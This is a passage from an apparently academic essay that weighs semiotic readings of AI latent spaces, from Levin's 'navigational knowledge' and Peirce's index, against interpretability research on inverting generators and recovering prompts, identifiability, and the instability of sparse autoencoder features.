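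Levin derives a theory of what a model knows from these properties. In this theory, a vector's meaning is its position. The model moves along the surface to places where no training example lay, rather than reasoning by rules or reshuffling its training data. He calls this ability "navigational knowledge" and says it depends on position instead of definition, arises through movement instead of retrieval, and is limited by the shape of the surface.

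Levin argues that this is more than interpolation, the filling of gaps between known points, because interpolation takes place in a space that one already has, whereas a model must first discover the surface. He answers the worry that all the meaning was already in the training data with the analogy of a river, whose water carves a bed that then sets courses the original water never took. This is a fair explanation of how a model could produce something new, but "knowledge" usually requires more than novelty, and Levin grants that the surface encodes coherence and not truth.

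Levin's account of error also changes. In *Epistemology of Generative AI*, a hallucination stays on the learned surface and comes from the same process as a creative idea. A month later, in *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (2026), it is a departure from the surface into regions where the surface thins out or breaks. Measuring how far the activations had strayed from the surface might catch false answers if the second account were right, but would fail if the first were. Levin doesn't choose between the accounts or propose this measurement.

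The later paper also describes people as navigators who explore a model through prompts and adjust course as they go. It describes the latent space as one that "can be navigated but not completely mapped". That puts Levin somewhere between the sceptics and the engineers. He thinks people can find their way around the space, relying more on a sense of direction gained through practice than on a full description.

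### Trained vectors are not random

All the figures for length and angle assume that coordinates are drawn independently. Training makes coordinates depend on one another, because otherwise they could not record anything about language. Levin acknowledges the idealisation but says research consistently confirms the same tendencies in practice, including near-orthogonality.

There is evidence against this for BERT, his own example. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an average cosine of around 0.99 between BERT vectors for different texts, each averaged over the words of a text. Random directions would have an average cosine of 0, more than 27 standard deviations lower. The paper reports 0.9999 for the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a small language model with a different architecture. Averaging over a text probably exaggerates the similarity, since it cancels much of what makes individual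 words different. But *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes the same crowding into a narrow cone for the vectors of single tokens.

A part shared by all the vectors could produce such figures. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two vectors is then 100/101 ≈ 0.99, and subtracting the shared part reduces it to 0. Levin's quiet room may therefore be an accurate picture once the shared part is removed. Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar when they subtracted the average over all emotions from each emotion vector. But the resulting angles depend on which average researchers choose to subtract.

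*Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024), a study of word vectors for the history and philosophy of science, sensibly measured the average cosine of random word pairs instead of assuming the value for random vectors. It took 100,000 pairs from each of its text collections and measured them in five models. This baseline matters because a cosine of 0.5 would be unusually high in a space where the average is 0, but unusually low where the average is 0.99.

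Levin's fourth property partly answers this objection. He says that meaningful vectors lie on a structured surface against a random background, not that they are random themselves. But if so, the first three properties describe regions that contain few of the model's vectors, and his explanation depends almost entirely on the surface.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether there is such a surface. They took the vectors that four open language models assign to tokens before any processing, and counted how many tokens lie within a given radius of one token. On a smooth surface with d dimensions, the count should grow roughly as the radius to the power d, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius should give a roughly straight line with slope d. Around the token "#" in GPT-2 they estimated a slope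 of about 53, so increasing the radius by 1 per cent takes in about 69 per cent more tokens. A sudden change of slope means that the surface has a kink there, or at least bends very sharply.

All four models had tokens with changes too large to attribute to chance, and three of the four also failed a looser test that allows the number of dimensions to fall as the radius grows. Many of the irregular tokens were word fragments or could appear only at the start of a word. Llemma 7B and Mistral 7B have identical sets of tokens but differed considerably in where their irregularities were.

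This counts against Levin's claim that nearby points always have similar meanings and that one can pass smoothly between them. Later layers, where a model has combined each token with its context, could still contain smooth surfaces, but Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the tokens carry through to the output. Someone using Levin's method to navigate the space would do well to check first that the region is smooth.

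### What a vector is an index of

Levin claims that these vectors are indices in Peirce's sense. Training gives the vector for "king" its position; no programmer assigns it by convention, and the vector doesn't look like a king. He expects the objection that Peirce's indices involve physical causes, as when wind turns a weathervane, and replies that the connection here is "statistical-causal". Millions of uses of the word set the vector's position, and Peirce required only that the object really affect the sign.

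The reply works, since nothing in Peirce's definition requires the causal chain to be short. According to *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), the more an artificial agent's private state determines which message it sends, the more that message is an index of the state. By the same criterion, a word vector is an index of whatever determined it. The word "unicorn" gets a vector by the same process as "king", with sensible neighbours, though no unicorn ever affected anyone. Its vector is an index of how people write about unicorns, and the vector for "king" is likewise an index of how people write about kings. Actual kings affect that vector only as far as they influenced the writing.

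Levin sometimes attributes the position of the "king" vector to the structure of human linguistic practice. But people use the word "king" by convention, so the vector is an index of a convention, and his contrast between symbols and indices is less sharp than it sounds.

He also conflates Saussure's value with the index. He often says that a vector gets its meaning from its neighbours, such as "queen" and "ruler", which is value. An index needs no neighbours, since a single column of smoke in an empty landscape still points to a fire. A vector can have both a value and a cause, but it can keep the same value with a different cause. If someone had typed the same table of counts by hand, making up every number, "sheep" would still lie at the same angle to "lamb" but would no longer be an index of how anyone uses the word.

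In *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026), Levin locates the index in the boundary that a simple artificial neuron draws. The neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which divides the space in two along a flat boundary. Levin compares this boundary to a weathervane, because what it distinguishes depends on the data it is given. In a space with enough dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any grouping of a limited number of points, though Levin grants that real data are not random points.

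The weathervane comparison seems to fit the activation better than the boundary. The current prompt affects the activation, whereas the boundary depends only on the weights and stays the same whatever the input. This supports the general case for reading the space as a system of signs. Peirce held that a bullet hole is a sign of a shot whether or not anybody recognizes it as one, and an activation can likewise be an index of the prompt before anyone reads it.

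### Whose geometry is it?

A vector's position depends partly on the texts and partly on what the model's builders choose to count, how many dimensions they use and how they measure similarity. If we drop the column for "price" from the table because the word seems uninformative, the cosine between "sheep" and "mutton" falls from 0.40 to 0.25. A reader of the space could easily mistake the effect of such a choice for a fact about English.

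Stine and Deitrick (2025), in *The Differential Meaning of Models*, offer a way to tell. They start from Peirce's remark that a sign stands for something to somebody, and treat the model as a mechanical "somebody" whose view depends on how people built it. They then define the meaning of a set of symbols S as the set of relations between them:

f(S | θR, d) = { d(θR[sᵢ], θR[sⱼ]) }

Here R is the collection of texts, θ the processing that turns it into vectors, and d the measure that compares two vectors. For the three words in the table, with the cosine as d, the meaning is the set of values 0.40, 0.81 and 0.81. Dropping the "price" column changes these to 0.25, 0.79 and 0.79. In this framework, the difference between the two sets is the meaning of the decision to drop the column, and a decision that changes nothing is "meaningless".

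They tried this on 24,378 album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork, using topic models, an older technique that describes each text as a mixture of topics. They trained ten models for each of nine numbers of topics, from 5 to 1,000, and gave each of the 90 models its own random starting point. Each model produced a table of how different 1,000 of the reviews were from one another. To compare two tables, they used the Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch that remains after one shape is shifted, rotated and rescaled to fit another. Identical shapes score 0, and comparisons with random tables scored close to 1.

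Two models that differed only in their random start had an average distance of 0.33 with 5 topics and 0.25 with 200. So part of what one might read in such a space comes from chance, and how much depends on the number of topics. But models with 100 topics differed from those with 200 by 0.27 on average, hardly more than models of either size differed among themselves (0.26 and 0.25), so the choice between 100 and 200 mattered little, at least for these reviews.

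The results also bear on Levin's collapse of distance. The researchers compared each model with a table in which all reviews are equally different from one another. The average mismatch fell from 0.995 with 5 topics to 0.88 with 1,000, so more dimensions brought the models slightly closer to uniformity but left them far from it.

Stine and Deitrick present the test only as an illustration, and it uses topic models, which are much simpler than image generators or chatbots. Their framework compares what models do to meaning but does not try to explain how the models work inside. Agreement between models also doesn't establish accuracy, since 90 models can share a mistake. But the method gives semioticians a check that Levin's theory lacks, because an interpretation that disappears when someone changes the random start was probably never about the texts.

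### Meaning in circulation

All of these proposals place at least some meaning in the space, but Picca (2025), in *Not Minds, but Signs*, denies that any is there. On his view, a language model recombines signs, and meaning arises as texts pass between prompts, models, readers and the wider culture. Using Peirce's triad, he argues that the model produces signs but has no access to their objects through experience, and that the interpretants form in the people who read the signs.

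In one of Picca's examples, ChatGPT rewrites the opening of Dante's *Inferno* in digital slang. Dante's traveller, lost in a dark wood, now has a faulty GPS. Picca reads this as turning a spiritual crisis into a technical malfunction, and solemnity into ironic detachment. A reader who knew nothing of Dante would miss the contrast, and one who had never used a GPS would miss the joke. Nothing in the model's vectors could establish which reader's interpretation is right. Picca compares such a text to Luciano Berio's *Sequenza I*, a flute piece that leaves some decisions to the performer, and calls both "open works", a term he borrows from the semiotician Umberto Eco.

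This is persuasive about what the text means to people. But Picca also wants to study observable signs instead of "hypothetical internal states", and those states are not hypothetical. Lindsey and colleagues changed a model's answer by swapping its Texas features for California ones. Picca's own descriptions also depend on internal states. He writes that prompts selectively activate a model's "latent potentials", and that the model picks up the frame a prompt sets and amplifies it. A model could not respond differently to a request for slang and a request for a legal argument unless its internal states differed between the two.

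Levin and Picca both draw on Peirce, but on different parts of his theory. Levin's argument depends on the index, a sign tied to its cause, and that tie can exist without a reader. Picca is concerned with the interpretant, which for the slang version of Dante depends on who is reading. A vector could be an index of a billion sentences about forests without determining whether a reader finds a forest with no GPS signal frightening or funny.

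## Whether an output can be traced back to the internal state that produced it

Smoke is useful as an index because a walker can follow it to the fire. If a picture is an index of the latent state that produced it, we would want to trace it back in the same way. Leone denies that anyone can trace a meaning back to the system behind it. Whether someone can trace a picture or a sentence back to the state that produced it depends mostly on how much of the run was saved.

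### Forwards, backwards and the log

Tracing forwards is easy. A generator's output follows from its weights, its input and the random numbers it draws. Those numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, so anyone who fixes the seed, weights, prompt and settings also fixes the picture. (Exact repetition may require the same hardware and software, since computers can round differently.)

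Recovering the latent numbers from an output is harder than computing the output from them. Suppose we know only that one of the toy generator's blobs has a brightness of 4. Because b = 2·z1 + z2, the latent point could be (1, 2), (2, 0), (0, 4) or any other point on the line through them. If we also know that the blob's roundness is −1, adding the two rules gives 3·z1 = b + r = 3, so z1 is 1 and z2 is 2. A third latent number would make the answer ambiguous again, because two measurements can't fix three unknowns.

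An engineer who logged a run's prompt, seed and settings can rerun the model with them and record every activation along the way. Harvard GSAS says that not even the developers of Adobe Firefly, an image generator, can really explain how a prompt becomes a picture. Even if this is true, developers who keep such a log can replay the process as often as they like. Someone who finds the picture online has only the pixels and must infer the prompt, seed, settings and activations from them.

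In *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative AI Through Search-Based Data Influence Analysis*, Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues (2025) look for the training images that influenced an output rather than the internal state that produced it.

### Searching for a GAN's latent state

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, survey methods for finding a latent code from which a trained generator can faithfully rebuild a given image. One approach, which *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) describes, is to search for a code whose image closely matches the target:

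1. Guess a code z and generate the image G(z).
2. Measure its distance from the target image x, for example as ‖G(z) − x‖².
3. Change z a little in the direction that reduces this distance fastest.
4. Repeat until the distance stops shrinking.

For a toy blob with brightness 4 and roundness −1, a search from (0, 0) starts with a misfit of 4² + 1² = 17. One step of size 0.1 leads to (1.4, 1), where the misfit is 2, and further steps approach the true state, (1, 2). If the search uses only the brightness, it ends at (1.6, 0.8), where the brightness is exactly 4 but the roundness is 0.8. A search from another starting point can end at a different state on the line where brightness is 4. A perfect match therefore doesn't prove that the search has found the original state.

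The other common approach is to train an encoder on generated images, whose codes are known. Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, did this for a StyleGAN that generates faces. When they encoded and rebuilt images, the mean squared error was 0.026 for faces that StyleGAN had generated and 0.251 for a set of unusual real faces. The rebuilt images of the real faces kept the background, pose and lighting, but the faces became more conventional. Searching directly for the codes also failed on the unusual faces, although it was almost perfect on generated ones.

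Asperti and Tonelli suspect that this StyleGAN cannot generate such faces. The toy generator would have the same problem if its latent numbers had to lie between −1 and 1. Its blobs could then never have a brightness above 3, and a search for a blob of brightness 4 would return the nearest blob it could find.

Inversion returns a latent code even for a photograph of a real person, which no latent state produced. This is useful for editing, since one can change the code and generate an altered version. But tracing a picture to a latent state requires separate evidence that the generator made it. A small reconstruction error is only weak evidence, because a good generator can also closely approximate many real photographs.

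### Running a diffusion model backwards

Many diffusion models add fresh random noise at every step, so the starting noise alone does not determine the picture. A sampler called DDIM leaves this out. Each of its steps computes a slightly cleaner image from a noisier one:

x(t−1) = a·x(t) + b·ε(x(t), t)

Here ε is the network's prediction of the noise, and a and b are fixed numbers for that step. *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion* (2025) describes inversion as running this process backwards from the picture to the noise. Rearranging the formula gives

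x(t) = [x(t−1) − b·ε(x(t), t)] / a

The noisier image, x(t), appears on both sides of the equation, so one would already need it to calculate it. The usual remedy is to use ε(x(t−1), t) instead, which assumes that the network predicts nearly the same noise for two neighbouring images. According to *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025), DDIM is invertible in the limit of infinitely small steps.

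An invented picture made of a single number shows the error. Let the predicted noise be the square of that number, and let each step subtract a tenth of the noise. The step turns 2 into 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Reversing it adds back a tenth of the square of 1.6, which gives 1.6 + 0.256 = 1.856 instead of 2. Two half-sized steps take the number from 2 to 1.8 to 1.638, and reversing them gives about 1.93, so the error is about half as large.

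With steps of realistic size, these errors build up. *FreeInv* (2025) finds them slight at each step but not negligible over a whole run, and *There and Back Again* (2024) reports that the recovered noise deviates significantly from the true starting noise. *Task-Oriented Diffusion Inversion for High-Fidelity Text-based Editing* (2024) notes that the problem is worse for recent models that need only a few steps, because images at neighbouring steps then differ more. The predicted noise also depends on the prompt, so someone who has only the picture must guess both the prompt and the model.

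Even a rough estimate of the starting noise may be enough to identify the seed if the company running the model logged its seeds. The grid that Stable Diffusion denoises can hold 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so the cosine between two unrelated noises is typically about 1/√16,384, or 0.008. If a recovered noise had a cosine of only 0.1 with the true one, that would still be nearly 13 times as large. Provided the errors don't push all recovered noises in the same direction, the company could find the right seed in a very long log and replay the run exactly. Inversion is therefore of interest for watermarking, the subject of *Hidden in the Noise* (2024).

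### When no single layer holds the picture

Schaerf applies Fazi's idea of synthesis to image generators and distinguishes two kinds. In "synthesis in a strict sense", one compact latent space determines the whole output, as in a GAN. Diffusion models perform "synthesis in a broad sense", where the representation is spread across layers and only all of them together contain the full information. Even the exact starting noise reveals little about what a picture shows, because according to Schaerf it affects only the composition.

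The evidence comes from the layer-by-layer experiment that Schaerf summarises. Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) give the full design in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*. They studied the shortcuts that carry information around the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. In one example, they generated an elephant and saved what each shortcut carried at every step. They then started again from the same noise with a prompt for a zebra, but overwrote some of the shortcuts with the saved values. This is activation patching applied to pictures. They replaced the twelve shortcuts in groups of three, and also tried the bottleneck itself, the h-space:

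| Part taken from the elephant's run | Effect on the zebra picture |
|---|---|
| h-space | Almost imperceptible |
| Shortcuts nearest the bottleneck | Slight |
| Second group out | Elephant's outline and savannah, with the zebra's stripes and colours |
| Third group out | Random distortions |
| Outermost group | Like blending the pixels of the two pictures |

Within the second group, one shortcut on its own changed only the structure of the foreground and another changed very little, but together they determined the layout of the whole picture. Testing each shortcut separately would have missed this. Replacements in the first half of the steps determined the content of the foreground, and those in the second half determined the background. So a combination of layers over hundreds of steps gave the picture its elephant-shaped outline.

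Schaerf and colleagues support this division of labour mainly with example pictures, and the division differs in other models. Earlier studies found that the h-space controls high-level content, but most of them used models without prompts, trained on narrow collections such as faces. In Kandinsky, another image generator, all the important layers are in the half of the network that enlarges the image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux have no such halves, but their layers still have different functions. A map of what each layer does in one model can therefore mislead someone tracing the output of another.

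A picture produced by broad synthesis can still be traced. The activations of the whole run determine it, and the experiment found the part that carried the layout. But there is no short code to recover and identify as the state that produced the picture.

### Pushing one latent number out of range

A GAN generates each output from a short list of numbers, so one can ask what each number controls. Gašper Beguš, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a GAN on 5,463 snippets of spoken English. Most began with p, t or k followed by a vowel, as in "pit", and about a tenth had an s before the p, t or k, as in "spit". The generator turned 100 latent numbers, each between −1 and 1, into about a second of sound.

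For *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (2020), Beguš generated 3,800 sounds and marked by hand the 271 (7 per cent) that contained an s. Beguš then used a regression to find the seven latent numbers that best predicted an s. With all seven set to the ends of their range, 73 of 100 new sounds contained an s or something like it.

Beguš then set one of the seven numbers, z11, to values outside the range used in training. With z11 at −15 and the other 99 numbers random, 87 of 100 sounds had an s. At −25, 96 did. Moving z11 in small steps from −4.5 to 4.5 made the hiss of the s fade until it disappeared. This is good evidence that z11 helps to cause the s, since nothing else changed.

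A listener who hears an s still cannot conclude that z11 was low, because at least six other variables can help to produce one. Extreme values can also be a poor guide to ordinary ones. Two further variables often produced an s when set to 4.5 or −4.5, but mostly did not within the training range, and Beguš suspects that the s at those extremes may be a side effect of something else. The number of variables involved also depends on the property. *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) reports that a speech GAN used only two to represent reduplication, in which a language repeats part of a word.

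Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) applied the method to sperm whales in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*. They trained a GAN on 2,209 recordings of codas, the short series of clicks that the whales exchange. Its input was 95 random numbers and a five-bit code. Alongside it, they trained another network to recover the code from the sound alone, which pushed the generator to give the bits audible effects. This gave the GAN its own inversion network, though only for the five bits.

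The researchers drew 2,500 sets of random numbers and, for each set, varied one bit at a time across many values between −1 and 12.5, so they could compare codas whose inputs differed in only one bit. Within the training range, the effects of the bits were entangled. Beyond it, bit 0 affected the average frequency of the clicks more than eight times as much as any other bit did.

The result for the number of clicks is less clear. Beyond the training range, raising bit 1 added clicks on average, while raising any other bit removed some. Three of the other bits had slightly larger effects than bit 1, but the researchers assign the number of clicks to bit 1 because the effects of the others levelled off at high values. They trained another model with six bits and again found one main bit for the number of clicks, but it was bit 0, so these labels hold only for one trained model.

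Beguš and colleagues also found that bit 3 affected how much the sound varied from click to click. Nobody had thought that the frequency of the clicks or its variation mattered to the whales. A follow-up study found corresponding patterns in real codas and compared these patterns to vowels and diphthongs. Probing a latent space can therefore lead to discoveries about the world outside it, although the patterns do not prove that the whales mean anything by them.

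*Latent Spacecraft*, the Antikythera project that Beguš co-wrote, says that the technique can "causally extract" what each latent variable represents. The word "causally" is fair, but the claim about each variable is too simple, because seven variables share one sound. The essay's best example is more modest. A GAN trained only on single words began to join them, as in "suit greasy", and the researchers traced this to negative latent values. Such experiments are practical because the code has about a hundred numbers, which is one reason Nina Beguš, another co-author, prefers GANs to large language models for this work.

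### From a hidden state back to the prompt

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) concludes that language models are invertible when their inputs are restricted to real ones, though not in the strict sense, for arbitrary inputs. The models seem hard to trace backwards because many of their operations can turn different inputs into the same output. Normalisation, for instance, rescales activations and so can erase differences in their size.

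In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that standard transformer language models are injective, meaning that any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. The result holds with probability one for a model that starts with random weights and is trained for any finite number of steps.

A model with one weight, w, illustrates the proof. It turns prompt 1 into the state w and prompt 2 into 2w. The two states are equal only if w is exactly 0, which has probability zero when w is drawn from a bell curve. In a real transformer, the distance between two prompts' hidden states is a very smooth ("real-analytic") function of all the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and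 colleagues need only one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states, and they show how to construct it. They then prove that the probability of landing in the set remains zero after training steps.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. It also allows deliberate exceptions, such as giving two tokens the same starting vector. So the researchers looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions in more than 343 billion pairs per model, by their count. They also found none in models with heavily rounded weights.

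Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses this to recover a prompt from the hidden states in one layer. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the earlier ones, so SIPIT can try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, keep that token and move on to the second. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, but SIPIT needs at most about a million tries (20 × 50,257). It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Anyone who stores hidden states is therefore in effect keeping a copy of what the user typed.

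SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position to reconstruct a prompt. The last hidden state would be enough in principle, but nobody has an efficient method for using it alone yet. The model's answer alone contains much less information. "Austin" could answer a question about Dallas, the capital of Texas or the location of the University of Texas's main campus, and the hidden states behind these replies all differ. Other methods reconstruct prompts approximately from a model's outputs, and they do better with the probabilities of possible next tokens than with the text alone.

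Nikolaou and colleagues think their theorem gives causal analysis a sound foundation, because when a method fails to find some information about the prompt in the last hidden state, the reason cannot be that the information is missing. This is true, but it also makes a successful search less informative. If the state contains everything about the prompt, finding the colour green in it does not prove that the model used green to answer, as Anthropic's experiment with two "green" features showed.

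The theorem also holds before training, when a model's answers are gibberish, so injectivity cannot explain why a trained model's answers are good. SIPIT could recover the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, word for word, from the model's hidden states, but we would still not know whether the model had represented Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin.

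## Whether the evidence singles out one causal account

The Dallas experiment gave the results one would expect if the model first identifies the state and then its capital, but other accounts might also predict those results. This problem of identifiability is the strongest technical form of the claim that the latent space is unknowable, because a sceptic can raise it even after accepting that internal states cause outputs and that people can describe those states in plain words.

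### Turning the axes of the toy generator

The toy generator paints a blob with brightness b = 2·z1 + z2 and roundness r = z1 − z2. Suppose it draws both latent numbers from a standard bell curve, as a VAE does. A second generator uses the latent numbers w1 = −z2 and w2 = z1 instead, which amounts to turning the axes by a quarter of a circle. To paint the same blobs, it needs different rules:

b = −w1 + 2·w2

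r = w1 + w2

The first generator's state (1, 2) corresponds to (−2, 1) in the second, and both give b = 4 and r = −1. The two states are equally probable because their probability depends only on their distance from zero, and 1² + 2² equals (−2)² + 1². Nobody could tell the generators apart by looking at blobs, however many they saw. Yet raising the first coordinate by one, which adds one unit of roundness in both generators, adds two units of brightness in the first and removes one in the second.

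Turning the axes by only an eighth of a circle gives a third generator:

b ≈ 0.71·w1 + 2.12·w2

r ≈ 1.41·w1

This version looks tidier because a single coordinate now determines roundness. The blobs are no better evidence for it than for the other two versions, though a researcher might mistake its tidiness for a discovery about how blobs form.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general result of this kind. In a disentangled representation, changing one real factor behind the data, such as the colour of an object, changes only one coordinate. Their theorem applies to any two or more latent variables that are independent of one another. There are then infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although

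∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere

so that every new coordinate depends on every old one. The eighth of a turn is such a function. (The quarter turn is not, since it only swaps the coordinates and flips a sign.) A generator built on z and another built on f(z) can produce the same data, and a representation that disentangles one of them must entangle the other. A method that sees only the data therefore can't be sure of finding the right representation, even with unlimited data.

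The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that favours one solution. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known factors, using six methods and 50 random seeds. The seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

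This limits what we can learn about the world from data and about a generator from its pictures. It is a problem for Dondero, who infers a model's organisation from its images. But anyone with the toy generator's weights can see which of the three versions they have, though they still can't tell whether its coordinates match the factors that produced the training data.

### Distances that survive retraining

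A rotation preserves the distances between latent points, but other changes of coordinates can alter them. Suppose two generators each make a blob from a single latent number. The first sets the blob's brightness equal to that number, and the second sets it equal to the number's cube. If each samples its latent numbers from a suitable distribution, they produce the same blobs equally often. Blobs of brightness 1, 8 and 27 have the latent numbers 1, 8 and 27 in the first generator but 1, 2 and 3 in the second, so they are evenly spaced only in the second.

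Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, instead measure the distance between two latent points by how much the output changes along a path between them. They decode points along the path and add up the changes. For the three blobs, this gives distances of 7 and 19 in both generators. When there is more than one latent number, there are many possible paths, and the distance is the length of the shortest. This distance doesn't depend on the coordinates, just as the distance from London to Sydney over the Earth's surface doesn't depend on the map projection.

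Syrota and colleagues prove that all equivalent models agree on these distances, and on angles and volumes measured in the same way. The proof requires smooth decoders that cover the same set of outputs and never map two latent points to the same output. Ordinary VAEs don't guarantee the last condition, so the researchers also tested the idea on a VAE for faces and on a model of handwritten digits that met all the conditions. They retrained from 30 random seeds and compared the same 100 pairs of images each time. In both cases, distances along the surface varied less between runs than straight-line distances did.

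Relations can thus be identifiable even when coordinates are not, which helps anyone who shares Saussure's view that a sign gets its value from its relations. But the result depends on how one compares outputs. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison, moving a striped shirt slightly to the left can count as a large change, even though a viewer would hardly notice it.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

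Someone with a network's weights knows exactly what it computes, but may not know which simpler account of the computation is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could enumerate a great many possible explanations.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could compute this in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answer 1 if the first condition is true and the second is false. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either condition is true.

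The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give every right answer without the rest of it, and found 85. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical steps that fitted the neurons' activations. On average, they could do this in about 536 ways per circuit, which gave 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested the candidates with a form of activation patching. For example, if a neuron holds "both", copying its activation from a run with inputs 1 and 1 into a run with inputs 1 and 0 should change the output from 1 to 0. They found 159 placements that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

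As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation with the first approach. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection, and so do two placements of the same algorithm. "Exclusive or" also has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so an explanation has little behaviour to account for. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A language model does far more, which may reduce the number further, but it also has far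 more parts, which may increase it, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues reasonably put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a smaller example of how ambiguity can arise and how an experiment can remove it. A network copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If we delete one neuron, the other still produces the right answers. Three circuits therefore give the right answers: A alone, B alone, and the two together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B.

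If we now set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the account in which only B matters predicts 0. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the account in which only A matters, so only the account with both neurons remains. More experiments can never increase the number of accounts that fit perfectly, and they may reduce it to one. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between the accounts.

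### A code book that can turn anything into anything

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to groups of neurons, but a network may spread an intermediate result over a whole layer. Researchers therefore often train an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates are meant to hold the algorithm's intermediate results. Researchers swap those coordinates between two runs, convert them back into activations and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm.

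Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can be as complicated as one likes. Any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always give different states, in every layer.
- Some state of each layer leads to each possible output.
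- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

The argument relies heavily on the second assumption, which is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models. If a layer's state identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect look up the input and output whatever intermediate results the algorithm would have had. Similarly, a cipher with a code book as long as the message can decode a shopping list as a sonnet, but only because the code book already contains the sonnet.

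The problem also arises with maps that people can train in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, say Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", so that the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. Using a complicated map, they aligned this algorithm perfectly with language models that still had their random initial weights and could not do the task.

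These maps did badly when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names. Testing on new names is therefore a good way to detect memorisation. Researchers can also limit it by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, which have little capacity to memorise. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect alignment only after full training, and the alignment improved roughly as the model's own ability did. But nobody has shown that networks always store information linearly, and there is some evidence that they don't. Researchers must therefore either risk missing information that is stored nonlinearly or allow maps that can find almost anything.

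This objection applies less to the Dallas result. Researchers trained the transcoder to imitate parts of the model, not to confirm a hypothesis about states and capitals, and each feature writes in fixed directions. They grouped the features by hand, but this gave them much less freedom than an eight-layer map allows.

### Features that change with the seed

The features a sparse autoencoder finds may depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. With about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30 per cent were shared across seeds. They conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, rather than a full list of what the model uses.

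Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which features recur across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a feature whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. This means an angle of at most about 46 degrees, which is far too close to be a coincidence in hundreds of dimensions. About 52 per cent of the features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, since the models and the matching rules differ.

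The unstable features mattered less, since removing them hardly affected how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations or how well GPT-2 predicted the next word, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings.

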